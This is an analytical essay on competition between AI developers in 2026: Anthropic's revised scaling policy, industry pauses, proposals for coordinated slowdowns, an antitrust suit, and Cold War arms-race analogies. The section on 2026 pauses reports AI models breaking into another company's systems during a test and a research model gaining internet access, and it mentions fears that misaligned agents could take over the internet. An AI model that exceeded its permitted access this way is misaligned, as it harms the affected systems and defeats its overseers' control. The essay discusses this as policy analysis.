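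Anthropic's policy allows for the same reasoning under the name *marginal risk analysis*, the argument that its own models add relatively little risk once one considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The developers of those other systems can make the same argument. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that would harm everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is 41%. If one company stops, the chance falls only to 34%, so a company that thinks its work is worth seven percentage points of risk will carry on. All five may reach that conclusion, each treating the risk from the other four as unavoidable, although they could remove the whole 41% by stopping together.

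Anthropic has set conditions on its use of the marginal-risk argument. If it relies on the argument when the absolute risk is high, it must report how its models and precautions compare with competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Ordinarily, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

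A simpler reason for rivals to discount any of these rules is that the company can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its old policy. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a competitor might get no warning. Semafor quotes a board member who described the new approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses had his crew do so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens.

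In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Many now expected it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. If Anthropic couldn't make the commitment, thezvi asked, "why should anyone else?" This is some evidence that the change lowered outsiders' expectations of restraint, but the executives of rival companies may never have believed in the limit.

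### The race to the top

Anthropic has always had a more hopeful account of how competition affects safety. Its chief executive restates this account, which he calls the "Race to the Top", in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He argues that a company that builds AI carefully can change how its rivals behave. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes and may have to match its practices to compete for staff. The company also helps the public oversee the whole industry by publishing detailed analyses of its models' risks.

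Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail," he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He rejects a common reading of "race to the top", that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

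If the effect is strong, it changes the payoffs in the earlier models. A developer that neglects safety would lose good researchers as well as risk everyone's future, so racing alone would be worth less to it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits Anthropic to respond in the same way. If a competitor finds a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. That exception shows the mechanism's limit, because companies have good reason to copy a cheap precaution that attracts staff, but less reason to copy a long delay, which is expensive and which rivals can profit from without copying.

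Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can push the others harder to improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

Whether Anthropic's influence on its rivals' safety practices outweighs its acceleration of the race depends on quantities nobody has measured. Suppose safety depends on how much useful safety work gets done between one generation of models and the next, and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier shortens that interval from twelve months to nine. Safety work across the industry would then have to become a third more productive to make up for the lost time. If Anthropic shortened the interval by only two weeks, an improvement of about 4% would be enough. Amodei says that Anthropic's record validates the strategy, and that it has often given up revenue or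 much of its commercial lead for its mission. Those sacrifices show that Anthropic would give up commercial advantage for safety, but not how much its rivals changed.

He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he is now convinced that developers need to slow down, and the essay proposes legislation for doing so.

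### A former employee's objection

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026 and came to lead a team that built tools for its researchers. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on November 26, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the sincerity of the company's leaders is part of the problem. People who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify each safety compromise that helps it stay there.

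Zarkesh describes a series of such steps at Anthropic. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. The letter lists the unilateral pause, since removed, among the safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. Steps that each look small can add up to a large loss. If a company gives up 5% of its remaining safety margin on each of ten occasions, it keeps about 60% of the original margin.

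Tan formalises a similar argument with the *saviour premium*, the extra motive to go first that comes from believing oneself safer. Tan takes that belief as given, whereas Zarkesh examines how such beliefs arise and survive. Much of Anthropic's case for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust others to lead. The more charitable it becomes toward competitors, Zarkesh writes, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". The company therefore has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, as do employees who would find it painful to conclude that their work had done harm.

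Developers say that they race because they expect rivals to defect. If Zarkesh is right, their need to justify racing may also lead them to expect defection. Even a small bias of this kind could matter, because in a stag hunt a little more suspicion can be enough to make a developer race.

Zarkesh thinks this distrust has already hampered cooperation, and worries that it will make Anthropic too suspicious of reasonable proposals for slowing down. One example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested basing industry-wide limits on this measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", but allows that OpenAI may expect to do well under such limits.

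The letter is one person's account, and Zarkesh infers the company's motives largely from the direction of its decisions. But Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with recent unilateral sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run, which are hard to explain if each compromise simply makes the next one easier. Amodei could also reply that distrust of a competitor may be convenient and still be correct. The letter does show that someone who worked inside the company and shared its premise came to see that premise as a source of bias.

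### Reasons and excuses

A company that wanted to race for money would have a strong reason to blame its rivals. Few people admire a company for dropping a safety commitment to protect its revenue, but many will forgive it for refusing to let a less careful competitor win. Anthropic's policy refers to a situation that "looks likely enough" to prepare for, and a company would write that whether it feared its rivals or found its old promise too expensive.

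The timing fits both explanations. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew a hundredfold between 2023, when it adopted the limit, and 2025, shortly before it dropped the limit, so a pause would have cost it far more money in 2026 than in 2023. Its rivals also grew stronger over those years, so Anthropic would have been more likely to lose its place at the frontier if it paused. The policy's text doesn't show how much each pressure mattered, and the people who wrote it may not have known either.

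Written rules make some excuses easier to detect. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards when no rival had released a comparable model, it could not cite the escape clause. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is well ahead is a harder test, because the company would have no close rival to fear but could still make money by continuing. A company that went ahead anyway would show that its rivals had not been the main reason. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence of its lead is clear, and a company looking for a reason to continue could usually find a competitor that might be about to catch up.

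## The companies' attempts to slow down together in 2026

Between July and November 2026, the leading American developers unilaterally paused or delayed some of their most advanced training. They also called on one another, and on governments, to slow down much further, and offered to do so together.

### From a petition to a delayed model

In July, employees of the companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that lists 1,171 signatories. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask their employers to slow down in the meantime.

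Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such common knowledge could help in a stag hunt, where each player holds back only if it expects the others to. But a company could know that its rivals want a way to coordinate and still doubt that they would keep an agreement.

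The first pauses followed accidents. Several of OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety. The pause covered some of its training and lasted two weeks. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Anthropic had only just disclosed its pause, so the pause could not have reassured rivals before then.

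Altman then raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories at a company meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, who cites Bloomberg. On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan for the whole industry. Two things had persuaded him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might attempt. His plan has three steps:

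- *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives a team from an outside organization, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess both finished models and the training process.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
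- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. The rest of the plan needs other companies or governments to join.

Altman agreed within hours and wrote that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, replied "Dario is right". Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* that Musk gave up nothing by saying so. President Trump, who had already said that pacing would give China an advantage, called the premise a "sick conspiracy" two days later.

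OpenAI soon stopped again. It later said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Its commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight are all voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories regard it as morally binding and left legislation for later (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed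 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Amodei, the accord also advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

Amodei published his second essay on November 30. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers someone would need to copy to steal it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone the work further if necessary. Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

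Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

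The table sorts these steps by whether a company took them alone or made them depend on others. None of them is legally binding.

| Date | Step | Kind | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' statement | Request to government | Almost none |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Unilateral | Two weeks of that training |
| Disclosed by early September | Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models | Unilateral | Several weeks of that training |
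| September 12 | Anthropic promises embedded evaluators; OpenAI follows | Unilateral | Loss of secrecy, but little or no speed |
| September 12 | Amodei proposes coordination among companies and governments | Conditional | None until others join |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unilateral | 11 days, and a later release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
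| September 29 | White House Accord | Joint, voluntary | Audits and internal controls |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays pretraining | Unilateral | At least six weeks for the next model |
| November 30 | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Unilateral, experimental | Probably a few days per model |
| November 30 | Amodei proposes legislation | Would be binding if passed | None until it passes |
| November 30 | OpenAI proposes shared limits | Conditional | None until others agree |

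### How much the companies gave up

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by pausing that long. But how much Anthropic would lose depends on what it does in the meantime. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now work on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a pause that was only a cover for racing. Embedded evaluators could answer the question if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and report on it.

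Even with a genuine delay, Anthropic is moving faster than it did a year ago. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

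The waiting period delays a company by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, they could do 14 days' work in 11.7 days, so the wait sets them back by 2.3 days. If it would double their speed, the wait sets them back by seven days. The rule therefore slows a company most when AI contributes most to its own improvement, which is when Amodei thinks a speed limit matters.

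Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work on alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That may be a larger sacrifice than the waiting period, since those employees would otherwise have been making the next models more capable.

Investors don't seem to have considered these measures a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although they had been trading for less than two weeks and the rise may have had other causes. If investors do reward restraint, a company might announce it to please them, so rivals can't treat the announcement as strong evidence of good intentions.

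### What fear of rivals would predict

A developer that expects its rivals to race should take small steps alone, offer large ones on condition that others join, and ask for ways to verify what the others do. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, gave a numerical example that shows why the size of the step matters. He imagined a developer that puts the chance of AI turning out well at about 80% if the developer builds it quickly itself, and about 60% if a rival does. If the two are equally likely to finish first, the overall chance is 70%.

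Suppose a six-week delay would raise the chance of a good outcome if the developer finishes first from 80% to 85%, but lower its chance of finishing first from 50% to 45%. The overall chance of a good outcome would rise to 71%. A six-month delay might raise the 80% to 90%, but if the rival kept going and the developer's chance of finishing first fell to 20%, the overall chance would drop to 66%. If both waited six months, the developer's chance of finishing first stayed at 50%, and the chance of a good outcome if the rival finishes first rose from 60% to 70%, the overall chance would be 80%. A developer with these beliefs would wait six weeks even if the rival kept going, but would wait six months only if the rival did too.

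Amodei's proposals have this shape:

| Measure | What Amodei wants for everyone | What Anthropic does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company admits them | It has begun working with them |
| Wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days | 14 days |
| Extra time for safety work | Ideally a year or two | At least six weeks |

Anthropic fully adopted the measure that barely slows it down, but only partly adopted the measures that slow it down more. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei describing 14 days as "much shorter" than the period he proposed. OpenAI's position is similar. It argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

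The demand for verification is also consistent with a fear of later defection. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In theory, such observers help because a developer that learns quickly of a rival's defection has less to fear from holding back. But they can report only on companies that admit them, and only on what those companies are doing now, which may be a poor guide to what they will do next year.

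Accurate reports can also alarm rivals. METR published an estimate that Anthropic was speeding up a few weeks before Amodei announced his delay. A competitor that read the estimate might conclude that Anthropic could safely call for a slowdown because it was already pulling ahead.

This gap between joint and unilateral steps is good evidence that rivals affect how far Anthropic holds back. Amodei proposed both in the same essay, under the same estimate of the danger, and the main difference is whether others have to take part. But the gap doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its rivals stopped. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers joint restraint to joint racing, but would keep racing if the others held back. The gap could also come from concern about rivals that are already racing, rather than fear of a later defection.

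Stronger evidence would be a case in which one company definitely slowed down and the others then did more to slow down themselves. A weak example came in the autumn, when Anthropic announced a delay after OpenAI had paused twice. RogerDearnaley suspected that OpenAI's pauses had made the delay easier for Anthropic. But the pauses were short and had ended before the announcement, and Amodei gave security and alignment as his reasons for the delay.

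Another commenter, Afterimage, did not expect Amodei to announce a sham pause now, because he would lose trust for a very minor gain. Afterimage made an exception for "the endgame", when superintelligence might be only months away. If rivals think the same, they can trust Anthropic in 2026 and still expect it to defect when defection matters most. That expectation could undermine cooperation before then, as in a repeated game with a known end.

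### Accidents, profit and favorable rules

OpenAI paused twice, each time after an accident and without waiting for anyone else, so fear of rivals is a poor explanation of its pauses. In September it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that depended on its own precautions, not on its rivals' conduct. On September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

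Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted Anthropic's delay in November. But accidents had already changed his view of the danger. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Accidents may therefore explain why the companies came to want a slowdown, and fear of rivals may explain why each would slow down only a little on its own. The two explanations combine, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where rising danger makes two firms want to stop but distrust can keep them racing.

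Commercial interest could also lead the companies to propose large measures while sacrificing little themselves. Fortune noted that both companies were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share offerings when they disclosed their summer pauses, and investors may prefer a company that seems to have its models under control. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position loses less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve paying customers.

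A joint slowdown would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead. 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a column for the *Beijing News*, accepts that the accidents were real but points out that the companies calling for a slowdown are the ones in front. The column also reports that Altman had decided OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it still had a great deal of safety work to do, which fits less well with commercial motives. Postponing a share offering is expensive, though a company may have several reasons for doing so and mention only the most flattering one.

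The companies may also hope to shape regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said in September that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Lotz wrote that by the end of November the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions were growing. A company that expects a law anyway has good reason to propose one it can accept. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a digest of press coverage, reports that the investor David Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft legislation sets a lower threshold for frontier models than Amodei's essay implied. A lower threshold could bring smaller competitors under the rules.

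Some of Amodei's proposals would be odd for a company that only wanted lenient rules. He wants a federal law that leaves states free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of a model whose safeguards haven't kept up with its capabilities. But he supports tighter chip export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as serve his stated aim of keeping authoritarian states from building AI first.

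No single motive explains everything the companies did. Accidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses. Fear of rivals explains why the companies did so much less than they asked for and why they wanted outside observers, but a company that mainly wanted to protect its profits would have behaved in much the same way.

### Too little, or on the wrong premise

Several critics thought Anthropic's measures were far too weak. According to Semblen, Andrew Yoon of the organization CivAI called even the proposed waiting periods "too fast", and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar renewed their call for a ban on superintelligent AI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that Anthropic's lobbying had undermined AI regulation. If he is right, Anthropic has weakened the only means of turning its conditional offers into obligations for everyone, which is regulation.

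Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but challenges the premise behind the measures. He objects that Amodei merely asserts that good choices can make the risks of AI very small. If careful work isn't enough to control superintelligence, he argues, a company that races toward it while setting a good example still draws others into the race, and the example it sets is "woefully inadequate".

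The premise also affects how much a developer needs to trust its rivals in order to cooperate. In the earlier stag hunt, joint racing was worth 2, and a developer raced if it thought the chance of its rival racing was above one third. If the developer believes that its own skill makes a race safer, so that joint racing is worth 3, the threshold falls to one quarter. A company that is confident in its own safety work can therefore give up on cooperation with less reason to distrust its rival.

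Amodei answers that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise isn't conditional on what rivals do, but the company itself would judge when to stop, and the people who would have to change their minds have built their careers and fortunes on the opposite view. He also argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them, but that researchers could use extra time well now.

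Altman and Brockman went further, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. In 2015, Altman had argued for starting a laboratory on the grounds that someone would build AI anyway. By that reasoning, a promise by OpenAI alone would not keep humans in control, because a less careful developer could build superintelligence instead. The promise protects people only if the other developers also make and keep it, and OpenAI's proposal includes no way to enforce it.

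Grech complained on September 17 that neither Altman nor Musk had defended pacing after Trump attacked it. Altman returned to the subject that month, telling the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. But a developer deciding whether to slow down would have seen its rivals quickly fall silent when supporting a slowdown became politically awkward.

### The antitrust suit

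On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They seek to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would give subscribers less for their money, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

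The alleged agreement took place almost entirely in public. The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination happened on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded in support. They say it began with the July statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to competitors agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

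Amodei had foreseen the difficulty, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

The plaintiffs can make a slowdown harder without winning. US antitrust law lets successful private plaintiffs recover three times their losses, so even a small chance of losing is costly for the companies. Suppose the legal risk lowers the value of joint restraint in the stag hunt from 4 to 3.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A developer will then hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 20% likely to race, instead of 33%. If the legal risk lowered the value of joint restraint by more than 1, restraint would be worth less than racing alone. The game would then be a prisoner's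 dilemma, and a developer would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back.

Each company also knows that its rivals face the same risk. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 25% chance that OpenAI wants to race, and a 15% chance that, if OpenAI wants to hold back, it will still drop out of a joint slowdown on its lawyers' advice. The total chance that OpenAI races is then about 36%. That exceeds even the original threshold of 33%, although neither company has become more eager to race. OpenAI can make the same calculation about Anthropic, and each can work out that the other's confidence has fallen.

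The threat of a lawsuit also discourages the conversations that would restore confidence. Two developers willing to stop together need to expect the same stopping date, and the simplest way to arrange this is to discuss it. A company might also ask about a rival's training schedule to check whether it has paused. The plaintiffs could present either conversation as evidence of an agreement. Embedded evaluators partly solve this problem because they can publish their findings without any contact between the companies, but they can't choose the companies' stopping date.

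Antitrust law may explain part of what looks like fear of defection. A cautious lawyer would tell a company to take only steps it is willing to take alone, to announce them publicly without asking for a promise in return, and to direct any larger proposal to the government. Anthropic did almost exactly this on November 30. Its leaders may therefore have been willing to trust OpenAI with a longer joint delay but unwilling to propose one directly. A waiver of the kind Amodei requested would help show whether the obstacle was legal risk or distrust. If the companies could legally agree on a longer delay and still did not, legal risk would no longer be a good explanation.

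## Past races and the accuracy of fears about rivals

A developer's distrust of its rivals may be justified. Governments have had to make the same judgment about weapons programs, and captured papers, satellite photographs and defectors later showed what their rivals had been doing. The United States greatly overestimated the German atomic bomb project during the Second World War and the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s, but in the 1970s it relied on a treaty that the Soviet Union was secretly breaking.

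### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. The fear was reasonable. HistoryNet points out that German physicists had begun research on uranium two years before the Americans. After an Allied raid, they had also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for a uranium reactor. According to a dissertation by Houghton, Americans believed that the German project was well ahead of the Manhattan Project.

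By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum. They continued some research but never built the huge industrial program that a bomb required. The Americans didn't know this and kept worrying because the physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later remark that this discovery came eight months before the first American test.

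The United States spent almost two years racing against a program whose leaders no longer expected to produce a bomb, and carried on for eight months after Goudsmit's discovery. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left the project at the end of 1944, but nearly everyone else stayed. The war with Japan continued, and the government had already spent most of the money.

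The fear thus better explains why the Americans began such an expensive and uncertain project than why they finished it. Similarly, an AI developer that builds data centers and makes promises to investors because it fears a rival will have other reasons to continue even if it learns that the fear was mistaken.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For the next few years, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The table compares American forecasts of the number of Soviet ICBMs with the actual number.

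| Forecast made in | Forecast for | CIA | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 500 | – | 2 at the end of the year |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | About 4 |

The figures in the first row come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The forecasts in the second row come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the figure of four comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The United States was actually ahead. Its first ICBM was ready for use in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and the country never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

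Soviet secrecy was one reason for the error. In the CIA study *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird explain that analysts had to prove a negative. One photograph could show that a missile site existed, but to show that there were hardly any, analysts had to search everywhere the Soviet Union might have put one.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also boasted about missiles he didn't have. When his son asked him why, he answered that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. Weakness may therefore lead a rival to pretend that it is racing.

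American forecasters made the problem worse. Until January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association, they told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* build, not how many it probably would. Forecasts of Chinese AI that start from how many chips China could obtain have the same weakness. The U.S. military services also knew that the missile estimates would affect their shares of the defense budget, and the Air Force, which stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest numbers.

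Satellite photographs and a Soviet informant settled most of the argument about how many long-range missile launchers the Soviet Union had. In early September 1961, American intelligence officials thought their estimate of 50 to 100 operational launchers was "probably too high", according to a document published by the State Department. Later that month the agencies reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25, in a report reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force disagreed. It thought the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963, at least twice as many as the other agencies expected.

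It is harder to say how much of the American build-up the false belief caused. Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. But the Soviet Union really had tested an ICBM and launched a satellite, so the exaggerated forecasts can't be the only cause.

The build-up also continued after the gap had disappeared. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as secretary of defense, McNamara (1967) listed 1,000 launchers for Minuteman missiles on land and 656 for Polaris missiles on submarines. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, he explained that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs in 1961 but could build many more, and that the United States built its own because it was unsure what the Soviet Union intended.

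This comes close to racing because of anticipated defection, since the Americans were arming against missiles the Soviet Union might build later. But McNamara also said that planners had to assume the worst plausible case. He said it was "in a sense" irrelevant whether the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike, because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate either way. A government that plans this way acts as if defection were certain, so evidence of a rival's good intentions has little effect on what it builds.

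By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The American build-up may have helped cause this, as in a self-fulfilling prophecy. But forecasters had already concluded in the September 1961 estimate that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. The forecasters may have been right about Soviet aims but wrong about how soon the Soviet Union would achieve them.

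### A treaty the Soviet Union broke

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program. Three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Many Western officials expected the Soviet Union to comply, partly because they thought the weapons had little military use.

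The Soviet Union instead expanded its program, much of it under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed about whether to believe them. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

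Anyone who predicted in 1972 that the Soviet Union would cheat on the treaty was right, and the other members had little chance of proving it for 17 years. Yet the United States suffered less from holding back alone than the 0 in the stag hunt table suggests, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against it. Holding back while an AI rival cheated would do similarly limited harm only if the rival couldn't turn its secret lead into lasting dominance.

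Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly continuing its own biological weapons program. He changed his mind after touring American sites in 1991. If the leaders who approved the Soviet program believed the same, they cheated partly because they wrongly expected the United States to cheat. But they may have wanted the weapons anyway and found the story useful for motivating scientists.

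### How often such fears are correct

The German and missile cases show that a false or outdated belief about a rival can drive a build-up. They can't show how often this happens, because historians mostly study races that took place. Governments probably left few records when they feared a rival's weapons program but waited and never had to act, or when they considered cheating on an agreement and decided against it.

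Famous cases can mislead readers about how often fears of a rival were correct. Suppose governments feared a rival's program 100 times and were right 70 times. If historians write about 10% of the correct fears but 30% of the mistaken ones, because mistakes make better stories, the well-known cases will include seven correct fears and nine mistaken ones. A reader who knew only those cases would conclude that most of the fears were mistaken.

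Successful cheating creates the opposite bias. If Pasechnik and other insiders had kept quiet, the Biological Weapons Convention might have seemed successful for much longer.

It can also be unclear whether a fear was false. If a government arms because it expects a rival to attack, and no attack comes, the rival may never have intended one, or the government's weapons may have deterred it. For these reasons, past races don't give an AI developer a reliable starting estimate of how likely its rival is to defect, so the developer has to look at evidence about that particular rival.

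### Whether China is racing

For American developers, the rival is usually China. They need to know whether China is racing to overtake the United States in general AI, and whether it would keep racing if the United States stopped. Most of the evidence concerns what China is doing now.

China's official policy can be read as a plan to overtake the United States in AI or as an effort to put AI to use across the economy. In 2017 China set a goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, which sounds like a plan to overtake the United States. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services, and aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide everything would probably care less about how many factories use today's models. But a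 published plan wouldn't reveal a secret project, and wider use of AI also brings in money for developing it.

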